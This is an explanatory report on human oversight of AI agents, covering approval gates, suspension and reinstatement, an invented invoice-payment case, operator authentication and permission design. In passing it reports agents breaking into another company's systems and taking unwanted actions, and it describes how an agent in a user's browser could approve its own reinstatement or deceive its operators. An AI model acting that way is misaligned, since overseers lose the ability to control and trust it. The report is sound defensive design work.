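# Human oversight of AI agents: operator authentication, review queues and responsibility for reinstatement

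## What do human operators decide about an AI agent?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, code or payments. Human oversight means monitoring the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. An agent that misreads a refund policy may pay the refund before anyone notices, whereas a user can still ignore bad advice from a chatbot that makes the same mistake.

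The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. That definition covers both a coding assistant on one programmer's laptop and a system that pays all of a company's suppliers, which need rather different supervision.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as work that an organisation deliberately assigns to particular people, who monitor the system and intervene when a risk calls for it. With an agent, those people decide whether to approve an action before the agent takes it, whether to step in while they watch it work, whether to suspend it, and whether to reinstate it. Suspending an agent stops it by reversibly removing its ability to act, and reinstating it restores some or all of that ability.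 An operator is a person with authority to intervene in these ways, though some laws use the word for companies instead.

### Approving actions and watching work

In action approval, a person decides whether an agent may go ahead with an action. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for programmers who build agents on its cloud services, uses an expense claim as its example. The software checks that the amount is valid, reports that it is waiting, and stops. A person then has seven days to approve or reject the claim. If they approve it, the software stores their name and processes the expense. If nobody answers, the programmer can have the software send the request to a manager or let it lapse. An approval can also cover more than one action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of agent products, has entries for whether users approve once or for all following actions and whether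 they can withdraw approval.

Engineers describe this arrangement as having a human "in the loop", in contrast to a human "on the loop", who supervises a running system and can interrupt it. People use both phrases loosely, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them more clearly by what happens if the person does nothing. With a person in the loop, the process produces no result without their contribution. With a person on the loop, the process can finish without them, and they can only prevent or change the result. Baum and Laux compare being in the loop to a gate and being on the loop to a switch. A payment that waits for a manager's approval has a gate, while one that goes out in ten minutes unless a manager cancels it has a switch, even if the manager looks at the same screen in both cases.

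An approval gate provides no oversight if the person routinely passes every request, as Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) note in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Approval can also come too late. If an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the request as notification rather than control. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop, because someone whose click the process needs is part of that process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term more loosely and counts approval checkpoints as one form of oversight among several. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since both sides want a person who actually examines what the agent is doing.

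An operator watching a live dashboard may catch an action before it takes effect, while one reading last week's logs can only change what the system does next. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who did this later kind of review. Each week the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on its behaviour.

The main reason not to require human approval for every action is the number of actions agents take. The Singapore Consensus holds that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and how reversible the action is. IMDA, the Singapore government's media and technology agency, likewise recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps.

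As users gain experience with an agent, they seem to choose to approve fewer of its actions one by one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required people to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving everything to monitoring the agent and stepping in.

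That's plausible, but interruptions are a weak measure of watchfulness. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The figures don't show how many bad actions went through while nobody was looking. They also come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for programming, where a mistake is often easier to reverse than a bank transfer.

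### Suspending an agent

An operator on the loop needs a way to stop the agent's work. TechTarget, a technology publisher, describes several. A hard stop cuts the agent's connections and revokes the keys that give it access to other systems. A session quarantine halts one faulty task or batch of transactions without crashing the agent, so people can fix the problem and resume. A circuit breaker acts without human involvement, for instance when spending passes a limit.

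An automated monitor that examines an agent's activity can raise an alert or pause the agent without waiting for a person. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose rules for robots under which confirmed signs of trouble narrow a robot's authority automatically, but widening it takes human review. They reason that people can easily lift a needless restriction, whereas the harm from a robot with too much authority may be permanent. They also distinguish suspension, which lasts while people investigate, from revocation, which follows when a re-evaluation finds that only retraining or a hardware repair would fix the fault. They acknowledge that they have no test results for this design.

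Eide and Holt distinguish between taking away a robot's authority and physically stopping it, a distinction the phrase "kill switch" obscures. A robot that freezes while lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair may injure the patient, so they would have it set the patient down safely before stopping. Similarly, a software agent that halts between two linked changes to a database can leave the records inconsistent.

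Suspending an agent also does not reverse the effects of its past actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example that cancelling an agent's use of a tool does not remove data the agent has already copied. Someone has to undo the damage separately.

### Owner, reviewer and approver

An article for ITWeb, a South African technology news site, advises businesses to walk through a possible failure before they switch an agent on, and to establish who would investigate, who would authorise the remedy and who could suspend the agent. Without clear answers, the technology team may assume that the business approved the agent's behaviour, while the business assumes that the technology prevents anything improper.

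Three roles cover most of this work. The owner is the named person responsible for the agent's purpose, permissions and upkeep. A reviewer is an operator who examines a case and recommends or makes a decision. An approver is an operator who authorizes an action or a reinstatement. A reviewer who can only recommend must pass the case to an approver, even when the answer looks obvious.

Gaube and colleagues illustrate such a division with a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans. A radiologist overrides a single wrong result, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends its use for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. Each has different information, and the committee's and clinical lead's decisions affect many more patients than the radiologist's.

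One person may hold several of these roles. The finance manager of a small firm could easily be the owner, reviewer and approver of its only agent. Users of coding agents often hold two roles without thinking about it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that these products ask the user for permission during the work, so the person who wants the task finished is also responsible for objecting to how the agent does it. Baum and Laux accept that combining roles is sometimes unavoidable, but warn of conflicts of interest and suggest an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation.

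Adding overseers does not automatically help, though. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that it would be unclear which of them was responsible.

### An invented case: the invoice agent

The following case is invented, but its central fault is realistic. ITWeb warns that an automatic retry can produce a duplicate after a payment request times out.

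A manufacturing company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and sends a payment request to the bank, about 60 times a day. A person must approve any payment above €25,000. The agent makes smaller payments without approval, but the finance staff can intervene if they see a problem. People are therefore in the loop for large payments and on the loop for small ones.

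At 10:14 the agent sends a request to pay a packaging supplier €18,400. The bank makes the payment, but the connection times out before its confirmation arrives. The agent takes the missing confirmation to mean that the payment failed and sends a new request at 10:15. The bank makes that payment too, so the supplier has now received €36,800.

At 10:21 a monitor that compares payments with invoices finds two payments for one invoice number. It raises an alert and suspends the agent by blocking its access to the bank and the accounting system. Forty-one invoices remain on the agent's work list, nine of them due that day. The supplier still has the second payment of €18,400.

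The alert opens a case in the review queue, the list of cases waiting for a human decision. The reviewer, a specialist in supplier payments, picks it up at 10:50. He finds one failed payment and one successful payment in the agent's log, but two successful payments on the bank statement. He asks the supplier to return the extra money and traces the fault to the retry, which the agent sent without asking the bank whether the first request had gone through. He recommends reinstating the agent on condition that someone corrects this.

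The agent's owner, who runs the company's finance systems, has an engineer change the retry step. At 15:30 the owner asks the finance manager, who is the approver, to reinstate the agent. She has the reviewer's report, a short description of the change and a reminder about the nine invoices. The company's sign-in system must verify her identity before her decision takes effect.

### Why reinstatement differs from approving an action

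A reinstatement request may look much like any other approval on the finance manager's screen, with a summary and a button. If the agent wanted to pay a single invoice of €30,000, she could check the supplier, the amount and the order, and her approval would cover only that payment. Reinstatement, by contrast, lets the agent resume making some 300 payments in a five-day week. She hasn't seen those payments, and most of the invoices don't exist yet.

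The finance manager's decision is a gate, because the agent stays suspended until she acts. But she is approving the agent's ability to act, and knowing about the duplicate payment tells her only a little about how the agent will use it. Baum and Laux describe a kind of control that people exercise ahead of time, by setting the limits within which a system will later make its own choices. Her problem is much closer to judging whether those limits are adequate than to judging whether one payment is correct. A blanket approval for all later actions raises the same difficulty, but reinstatement also involves a known failure, whose cause somebody may or may not have found.

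OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from that year in which the company paused internal access to a model that worked for long periods and had taken unwanted actions. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. One lesson OpenAI drew was that people have to ask what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed. An agent can take steps that each look acceptable but together lead to an outcome no approver would have agreed to.

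Unlike a fresh request, a restart may also involve actions left unfinished. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) study agents that resume work while the result of an earlier action is still uncertain. They separate permission to send a request from evidence of what an earlier request did. Suppose the invoice agent was waiting for the bank's reply on a payment to a second supplier when the monitor cut it off. The finance manager could properly authorise the agent to make payments again, and it might then pay that supplier twice, because her permission doesn't establish whether the earlier payment went through.

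What she should check, and who bears the loss if she approves and the agent fails again, are separate questions. She can refuse and have staff pay the nine urgent invoices by hand, restore the agent fully, or let it read and match invoices while a person approves each payment. The last option turns one large decision back into about 60 small ones a day and requires someone with the time to make them.

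## How does the system know who the operator is?

At 15:30 the finance manager has the request to reinstate the invoice agent on her screen. The review dashboard shows her name because she signed in at 08:40. It will accept her decision based on that sign-in unless someone has designed it to require further proof of identity.

Authentication means establishing which person or account is making a request, and authorisation means deciding what they may do. Many companies leave authentication to an identity provider, a service that verifies users' identities for other applications. With single sign-on (SSO), employees sign in once with the provider and can then open their email, the accounting system and the review dashboard without a separate password for each.

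### Signing in to the dashboard

*OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) defines a widely used protocol for this. In the protocol's most common form, the 08:40 sign-in goes as follows.

1. The dashboard redirects the finance manager's browser to the identity provider. The request includes the dashboard's identifier, the address to which the browser should return, and two random values called the state and the nonce.
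2. The identity provider checks that the return address exactly matches one that the dashboard registered in advance. It then authenticates her, or finds that she is already signed in.
3. The identity provider sends her browser back to the dashboard with a short authorisation code and the same state value. The dashboard compares that value with the one it tied to her browser at the start, so an attacker can't slip in a code from somebody else's sign-in.
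4. The dashboard contacts the identity provider directly, proves that it is the registered dashboard, and exchanges the code for an ID Token, a signed record of the sign-in. It also receives an access token, a credential for requesting data or actions from another service.
5. The dashboard validates the ID Token and opens a session for her.

The exchange in step 4 keeps the tokens out of the browser, where malicious software might copy them.

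Each check on the ID Token blocks a particular trick. A valid signature shows that the identity provider issued the token and that nobody has altered it since. Because the token arrives over a direct encrypted connection, Sakimura and colleagues also let the dashboard rely on that connection to establish the issuer. The dashboard compares the issuer with the one it expects, because two identity providers might use the same number for different people. It also checks that the token's audience, the applications that may accept it, includes the dashboard. Otherwise, whoever runs the company's lunch-ordering site could pose as the operator by presenting the token she obtained there to the dashboard. Finally, the dashboard rejects a token that has expired or whose nonce differs from the value it sent in step 1, since that token may come from an earlier sign-in.

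### What the ID Token contains

The pieces of information in an ID Token are called claims. The following claims matter most for a later approval, shown with invented values for the finance manager.

| Claim | What it records | Value at 08:40 |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The identity provider that issued the token | The company's identity provider |
| `sub` | An identifier for the user that the issuer never reassigns | 24400320 |
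| `aud` | The application that may accept the token | The review dashboard |
| `exp` | The time from which the application must reject the token | 08:55 |
| `auth_time` | When the user authenticated | 08:40 |
| `acr` | An agreed label for the kind or strength of authentication | "standard" |
| `amr` | The methods the user authenticated with | Password and one-time code |

An approval record, the stored evidence of who decided what and when, should identify the operator by `iss` and `sub` together. An email address is easier to read but less reliable. If the company later gives the operator's old address to a new employee with the same name, that person will also appear to have made the operator's decisions.

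Sakimura and colleagues make the sign-in claims `acr` and `amr` optional, and they require `auth_time` only when the application asks for it or sets a maximum age for the sign-in. A dashboard that never asks for these claims may receive a token that identifies the finance manager but contains nothing about how or when she authenticated. The label in `acr` has no universal meaning, so the company has to agree with its identity provider on what "standard" covers. The exception is the value "0", which indicates no confidence that the same person is actually there, and an application shouldn't accept it for access to anything of monetary value.

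Many companies still use SAML 2.0, a standard from 2005 that does much the same job. The identity provider signs an XML document called an assertion, and the browser usually carries the whole assertion to the application, so there is no code to exchange. The assertion has fields for the issuer, the user, the audience, the expiry time, and the time and type of authentication. The application can also ask the identity provider to authenticate the user again. For reinstatement, the choice of protocol matters much less than whether the dashboard requests and checks these fields.

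### Why a morning session is weak evidence

The finance manager's ID Token expired at 08:55, but she is still signed in at 15:30. This is not an error, because, as Sakimura and colleagues note, a token's expiry time is unrelated to how long the user's session lasts. The dashboard used the token once, to open a session, and has since recognised her browser by a cookie. Anyone who uses her unlocked laptop or copies the cookie can act in her name.

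The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines that federal agencies follow and other organisations may adopt. The current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), requires applications to reauthenticate users periodically to confirm that the person "has not walked away without logging out". An overall timeout ends the session after a fixed period, and an inactivity timeout ends it after a period without use. Neither would necessarily help here, because an overall timeout of eight hours would let her session run until 16:40, and a colleague who kept using the dashboard would keep resetting the inactivity timeout.

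A newer token doesn't prove that the operator is present either. An application can request a fresh ID Token from the identity provider without showing her a sign-in page, and the request succeeds if she still has a session there. The dashboard could therefore obtain a token at 15:30 whose `auth_time` is still 08:40. A developer who checks the token's issue time, rather than when the operator authenticated, would mistake it for evidence that she is present. Access tokens are even weaker evidence, because they can remain valid long after the operator has left, and NIST forbids applications to treat an access token alone as a sign of presence.

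The morning session is adequate for reading the reviewer's report, and probably for approving one small payment to a known supplier. But for a decision that lets software make 300 payments a week, the company should want to know that the operator is present when it is made.

### Step-up authentication

Step-up authentication is a fresh or stronger identity check that a system requires before a sensitive action. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) sets out a standard way for a service to request this check. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published it as RFC 9470. The protocol extends OAuth, the access-token system on which OpenID Connect is built.

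Suppose the finance manager presses "Reinstate". The dashboard sends the request, with her access token, to the service that controls the agent. The service finds that she authenticated at 08:40 with a password and a one-time code. It refuses the request with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and specifies what it would accept, for instance a security key used within the last 300 seconds. The dashboard sends her browser to the identity provider with those requirements. She uses her key, and the identity provider issues a new access token with an `auth_time` of 15:32. The dashboard repeats the request with the new token, and the service accepts it.

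The service that controls the agent imposes the requirement, so it also refuses a script that bypasses the dashboard and calls it directly. The requirement can also vary with the risk. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of a shop that asks for stronger authentication above a certain purchase price. A company could accept the operator's morning session when she lets the agent read invoices, and ask for the key when she restores its access to the bank.

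It makes more sense to ask the finance manager for the key after she has read the case and pressed the button, when a limit of a few seconds would be enough. If she has to authenticate before she opens the case and then spends ten minutes on the report, a 300-second limit will have passed by the time she decides, and she may learn to skip the report.

Renewing an access token changes neither `auth_time` nor `acr`, so an application can't use renewal to make an old sign-in look recent. An application can reserve the stronger token for the call that needs it and keep using the older one for routine work. This is sensible for a reinstatement, because otherwise every click in the next five minutes would use the token obtained with the key.

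The protocol can't ensure that a company's policy is sensible. Bertocci and Campbell acknowledge that a company can set requirements its users can't meet. If the finance manager's only key is at home, the system will correctly refuse her until she has it.

### Passkeys and approval prompts

The reliability of a fresh sign-in depends on the authentication method. An attacker can build a copy of the company's sign-in page, persuade the finance manager to enter her password and one-time code, and pass both to the real page within seconds. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the 2025 guidelines, therefore classifies neither passwords nor one-time codes as phishing-resistant.

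Passkeys defeat this attack. When the finance manager creates one, her device generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the identity provider. At sign-in, the identity provider sends a random challenge, and the device signs it after she touches a sensor or enters a PIN. The passkey works only for the site where she created it, and the signature covers the address of the site that requested it, so a copied page at another address gets nothing it can use.

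Some passkeys synchronise across a person's devices through a cloud account, while others stay on one phone or security key. At the second of NIST's three assurance levels, users must prove that they control two distinct factors, such as a device and a PIN, and the application must offer a phishing-resistant option. The highest level requires a phishing-resistant method whose key cannot be exported from the device, which rules out synchronised passkeys. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, made the same distinction when he welcomed a supplement on the subject that NIST (2024) issued and has since incorporated into its current guidelines.

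Requiring a device-bound key seems reasonable for anyone who can restore an agent's access to a bank account. But for a small firm whose finance manager now logs in with a password and a texted code, switching to any passkey would probably bring most of the benefit.

Many companies instead send a prompt to the employee's phone, which the employee approves with a tap. NIST no longer allows a version in which the person compares a code on both screens before approving. People approved without comparing the codes, and attackers exploited this by sending repeated prompts until someone accepted one to make them stop. The person must now transfer the code between the devices, for example by typing a number from the laptop into the phone. Choosing the number from a short list isn't enough, since the person might guess correctly. The sign-in also lapses after ten minutes, and NIST recommends limiting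 how many prompts a system sends. Even with these precautions, NIST doesn't count this method as phishing-resistant.

### Approving on a separate device

The finance manager may be on a train with only her phone when the request arrives. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for such cases, usually shortened to CIBA. Its intended uses include a bank teller authenticating a customer at the counter and a shopper authorising a card-terminal payment by phone.

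With CIBA, the dashboard sends a request directly to the identity provider, not through the finance manager's browser. The request includes a hint, such as an email address, that identifies her. The identity provider returns a reference number for the request and contacts her phone, where she authenticates and then agrees or refuses. The dashboard either checks repeatedly for the result or waits for the identity provider to send it. If she agrees, the dashboard receives an ID Token and an access token, as it would after an ordinary sign-in. If she doesn't respond in time, the request expires, after 120 seconds in the specification's example.

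A second device gives some protection against a compromised laptop, because the phone can show her a request that the laptop would have hidden or disguised. The details she sees there depend largely on an optional field called the binding message. Fernandez and colleagues intend it as a short text that appears on both devices so that the user can match them, and give the code "W4SCT" as an example. That code would help her connect the two screens, but she couldn't tell from it that the request concerns invoices. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity service, makes the field mandatory for one of its uses and requires a readable statement of purpose. "Reinstate invoice agent, full access" would fit in the field, but the reviewer's report would not, so she still needs another way to read the case.

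NIST's objection also applies to the binding message. If the finance manager only has to look at two codes and tap a button, she can skip the comparison, as people turned out to do. CIBA leaves the authentication method to the identity provider, which can require a passkey on the phone. The passkey protects the sign-in on the phone but can't establish who started the request on the other device. An attacker who has taken over her dashboard session could press "Reinstate" and wait for her to approve what looks like the request she was expecting.

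Fernandez and colleagues' partial defence is a user code, a secret separate from the operator's password that she must give before anyone can send a request to her phone. They suggest that web applications using CIBA for step-up authentication can normally do without the code, because they already know their user. That assumes the existing session is hers, which is what the step-up is supposed to check. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* includes a stricter profile of CIBA for financial data and similarly risky uses, which would be a good starting point for a company that approves reinstatements by phone.

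### Shared accounts and chat messages

All these methods identify an account, and they identify a person only if one person uses it. If four people in the finance team know the password for a single "finance approvals" account, the `sub` claim will be the same whichever of them pressed the button. A rule that two people must approve would also fail, because one person could approve twice or the system could reject a real second approver as a duplicate. Giving each person their own account with the same permissions solves this. Sharing a device is less of a problem because each person still has a separate account. NIST advises public services to let several people, such as members of a family, register the same phone.

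Approvals by chat message create a subtler problem. Suppose the agent's owner posts the reinstatement request in the finance channel, and the finance manager replies "fine by me". The chat service authenticated her earlier, perhaps weeks ago on a phone that stays signed in. The software that reads the reply receives a chat username, which it has to match to her account at the identity provider. It also has to determine whether "fine by me" answers the reinstatement request or an earlier message about Thursday's meeting. And if the company has allowed an agent to post in the channel on her behalf, she may not have written the reply.

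Email has similar weaknesses, and NIST prohibits its use for authentication over a second channel. Both are fine for telling her that a case is waiting. The message can link to the dashboard, where she reads the case and authenticates before she decides.

### Departures, revoked sessions and outages

Suppose the finance manager had left the company at noon and the IT department had promptly disabled her account at the identity provider. She could no longer sign in, but the dashboard session from 08:40 might stay active. NIST's *Session Management*, from the previous edition of the guidelines, explains that the identity provider and the application may each keep their own timer, and that the application's timer usually determines when the session ends.

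The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework addresses this gap. The identity provider sends subscribed applications a signed notice when, for example, an administrator revokes a session or disables an account. The dashboard can then end its own session at once, but only if it subscribes to the notices and acts on them. The service that controls the agent can also check with the identity provider on each request whether an access token is still active. Reinstatement needs neither mechanism if it requires step-up authentication, because someone with a disabled account can't complete a fresh sign-in. Revocation therefore matters most for the smaller approvals that a company accepts on an existing session.

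Disabling an account also has no effect on credentials that bypass the identity provider. If the finance manager knew a local administrator password on the agent's server, somebody has to change it.

Heavy reliance on one identity provider creates the opposite risk. When the provider is down, nobody can sign in, including anyone who needs to stop an agent that is sending duplicate payments. Organisations usually keep an emergency account with a credential that the dashboard can verify without the provider, such as a security key in a safe. Printed one-time codes would also work, though NIST doesn't consider them phishing-resistant. Several people need access to the safe, so the account is shared, and the company needs a separate log of who opened the safe and why. Alerting the security team to every use makes the account harder to misuse, and an occasional rehearsal makes it more likely to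 work in an emergency.

The emergency account could be able to stop agents but not restart them, which would make it far less attractive to a thief. This follows Eide and Holt's principle that restricting a machine should be easier than restoring its authority. During an outage the company may need to suspend the invoice agent immediately, but reinstatement can usually wait while staff pay the nine urgent invoices by hand. The exception is an agent whose absence is itself dangerous, for which somebody should work out the procedure beforehand.

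### Keeping the agent out of the operator's session

Human approval provides no check on an agent that can give the approval itself, which could happen without any hacking. Suppose the finance manager also uses an assistant agent in her browser, where she is signed in to the review dashboard. The assistant can open any page she can. If she asks it to "clear my pending tasks", it might press "Reinstate", and the approval record would contain her `sub`, her session and a plausible time.

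Letting an agent use a person's identity is a deliberate and sensible design for many kinds of work. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents help scientists run large computations on shared machines. Scientists sign in with their university credentials. The system creates a new token for the scientist at the start of each session, and every job that the scientist or an agent submits carries the scientist's identity. The facility can therefore trace each agent's actions to a user and keep them within that user's privileges. Case studies on the deployed system showed the mechanisms working as designed, though Thareja and colleagues describe their evidence as observational.

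The same design would be a mistake for approvals. If a token contains only the scientist's identity, the service can't tell the scientist from the agent, and reinstatement depends on that distinction. Pegasus AI Studio has separate controls for users to approve actions that change the system's state, but these would offer little protection if an agent could operate them with the user's token. An agent should have its own identity. The IETF's OAuth standard for exchanging tokens already allows an agent's token to name both the agent and the person it acts for. The service that controls the invoice agent could then refuse any approval whose token names an agent as the acting party.

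Step-up authentication helps only if the agent can't complete it. An assistant that reads the finance manager's email can also read a one-time code sent there, and one with access to her password manager may be able to use a synchronised passkey if doing so doesn't require her touch or PIN. A physical key that she has to touch is much harder for software to operate. Even with such a key, an agent in her browser could act just after she has authenticated for some other purpose, which is another reason to discard the stronger token after one request.

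### What single sign-on cannot show

Sakimura and colleagues define authentication as a process for reaching "sufficient confidence" that a person matches the identity they present. A company can authenticate an operator reliably and still know very little about the decision the operator then made.

In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico, which sells hardware security keys, argues that touching a key to approve an agent's action creates a signature bound to that specific request, and so gives cryptographic proof of human intent. The article is an opinion piece and reports no tests. It's right that a signature over the details of a request is better evidence than a session cookie. But an ordinary passkey sign-in signs a random challenge unrelated to invoices or agents, and engineers have to do extra work to tie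 an approval to the exact action. Even a signature over all the details shows only that someone touched the key while that request was pending. The finance manager, for example, might have meant to approve the case below it on the list.

Her own ID Token proves less than this, because the identity provider signed it. If she later denies having reinstated the agent, the token is good evidence that her account signed in at 15:32, but not of what she chose after that.

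A sign-in also doesn't show whether the operator understood the case. The identity provider would issue the same claims whether she read the reviewer's report twice and asked the engineer how the new retry step works before touching her security key, or touched it straight away because nine invoices were due.

Authority is the easiest of these to confuse with identity, partly because sign-in standards also use the word "authorisation". During an OpenID Connect sign-in, the identity provider must obtain what Sakimura and colleagues call an authorisation decision, which determines whether it may release information about the user to the dashboard. An administrator may have given that consent for the whole company years ago, and it has no bearing on whether the finance manager may reinstate this particular agent. The identity provider can add her job title or groups to the token, but a list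 from 08:40 may be out of date by the afternoon, and membership of "Finance" is not enough to establish who can restore access to the bank. The company has to decide who may do that, and the service that controls the agent has to check that she is permitted when she presses the button.

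## Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it?

The finance manager may restart the invoice agent only if her company's permissions allow it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards, describes several ways to organise such permissions.

### Roles and permissions

Under role-based access control, a company attaches permissions to roles, such as reviewer or approver, and assigns people to those roles. A new reviewer gets all of that role's permissions and loses them when moving to another job. This gives administrators less to maintain, but NIST warns that a role can give people access to information they don't need.

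The table below shows one reasonable arrangement for the company. It adds the treasurer as a second approver for decisions that give the agent access to the bank.

| Action | Who may take it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| View the agent's work and logs | Finance staff, reviewer, owner, finance manager, treasurer | Ordinary sign-in |
| Suspend the agent | The monitor, or anyone who can view it | One person is enough, and can give the reason afterwards |
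| Narrow its permissions | The monitor, reviewer, owner or finance manager | One person is enough, but widening them again counts as reinstatement |
| Reinstate it | Finance manager, joined by the treasurer if the agent regains access to the bank | Fresh sign-in by each approver, neither of whom made the repair |
| Change the rules | An IT administrator, with the finance director's approval | Neither of them can reinstate the agent |

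The rules in the last row include this table, the €25,000 threshold and the monitor's settings. Permission to change them is the most powerful permission in the table, because someone who holds it alone can grant themselves any of the others. They could also loosen the monitor until it no longer suspends the agent, which would make reinstatement unnecessary. NIST advises organisations to monitor changes to privileged roles for much the same reason.

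### Separation of duties and dual authorisation

Separation of duties means dividing a task among people so that no one can misuse it alone. NIST's control AC-5, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires organisations to identify which duties to separate and to set system permissions accordingly. One of its examples is that people who administer access should not also administer audits. At the invoice company, the IT administrator who edits the permission table therefore shouldn't be able to change the log of those edits.

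AC-5 is mainly about abuse, but separation of duties also catches honest mistakes. The engineer who rewrote the retry step presumably believes it works, and is unlikely to notice a case he forgot. The owner wants the agent back because staff are paying invoices by hand. Either could approve the restart in good faith and be wrong, so the company should give the decision to someone else.

Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve an action before it takes effect. NIST recommends it in control AC-3(2) to counter insider threats, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. In the invoice case, the service would hold the finance manager's approval as pending until the treasurer also approved. It would then have to check that the approvals came from different people, that both still held the role, and that both had approved the same request. If she approved read-only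 access and he approved full access, neither request would have both approvals. Her approval should also expire after a few hours, so that he can't use it on Friday when she gave it on Monday with older information.

A second approver may add less than the company expects. If the treasurer sees the finance manager has approved, he may assume she checked the repair, while she assumes he will. Gaube and colleagues found a similar uncertainty about responsibility in their hiring example. The dashboard can hide her decision until he has entered his own. The company can also ask them different questions, so that she might judge whether the reviewer has found the cause, and he might judge how much the agent could lose if the reviewer is wrong.

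Dual authorisation is a bad rule for suspending the invoice agent, because the agent could send more duplicates while one person looked for a second to approve the suspension. NIST advises organisations to consider this risk when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

### Temporary permissions

When the finance manager goes on leave for two weeks, her deputy needs permission to approve reinstatements. The usual mistake is to grant it and forget to remove it. NIST recommends removing temporary and emergency accounts automatically after a set period, not at the administrator's convenience, and the same approach works for a temporary role. Alternatively, the company could give nobody standing permission to reinstate agents. The finance manager would then request permission for one agent for one hour, but somebody would have to be available to grant it.

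NIST notes that a person who leaves a group may not lose their access until they next try to open the file or service. If the deputy's role ends at 17:00, the service should refuse her at 17:01, even if she still has the case open on her screen. NIST exempts accounts of last resort, such as the emergency account in the safe, from automatic removal because an expired account is useless in an outage.

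The agent's own permissions can be temporary too. The finance manager might reinstate it for one week with a limit of €5,000 per payment. When the week ends, the agent should lose its ability to pay until somebody renews it. If only the limit expires, the agent can again pay up to €25,000 without approval, even though nobody decided to restore that authority.

### Why restarting needs more authority than stopping

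A needless stop is easier to undo than a harmful restart, as Eide and Holt argue for robots. If a member of the finance staff suspends the invoice agent by mistake, some suppliers may be paid a day late, but if the finance manager restarts it by mistake, it may send duplicate payments that the company never fully recovers. The company can still restart a suspended agent the next day, when the engineer may know more about the fault.

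Suppose, to use invented figures, that paying by hand costs €400 a day in staff time, and that a repeat of the fault would cost €8,000 on average after the company had recovered what it could. Restarting the agent today instead of tomorrow saves €400 but risks €8,000, so the finance manager should do it only if the chance of a repeat that day is below 5% (400 ÷ 8,000), which means being more than 95% sure that the fault won't recur. Nobody would know the real probability so precisely, but a manager who is "fairly confident" in the repair probably isn't that sure.

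OpenAI applies similar reasoning to alerts about its own agents. It changed its procedures after some of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's responders must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

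Making agents easy to stop can also create problems. A disgruntled employee could suspend the invoice agent every morning, and an attacker might do the same to disrupt the company. If false stops are frequent, approvers could get used to restarting the agent without checking it. The company can limit these problems by recording who suspends the agent and withdrawing the permission from anyone who misuses it. It also needs an approver available outside office hours, because staff may hesitate to suspend an agent at night if they expect it to stay off until Monday.

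### Agents that are dangerous to interrupt

The risks are different if stopping the agent can itself injure people. For example, an agent might assign ambulances to emergency calls overnight, with two human dispatchers on duty where there used to be eight. If it begins sending some ambulances to the wrong side of a river and a monitor suspends it completely, every call waits for the two dispatchers, and the delay may do more harm than the fault. A rule that anyone may stop the agent and only two managers may restart it would be reckless here.

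A partial restriction is usually the better response. The agent could continue to rank calls and propose ambulances while a dispatcher confirms each assignment, or it could lose control of the districts near the river and keep the rest. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a tool that Axios describes as able to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, so an operator can stop only the part that is failing.

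Partial restriction, however, requires the operator to know roughly which part is faulty, and they may not know this at three in the morning. If an attacker controls the agent, or the agent is deceiving its operators, any access it keeps may be dangerous. Engineers also have to build and test the restricted modes in advance, and somebody has to staff them. Two dispatchers may be unable to confirm every assignment on a busy night, and the service would then need an older routing system to switch to.

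Making an agent's authority easier to narrow than to widen is still sensible, provided that the company has worked out what each agent should fall back to. The invoice agent can stop completely, while the ambulance agent falls back to a reduced service. An emergency may also justify a quicker restart than usual. NIST's catalogue includes an audited override, which lets people in specified roles bypass an automatic access control under specified conditions and records each use. The dispatch supervisor could use one to restore the ambulance agent without a second approver, then explain the decision to one in the morning.

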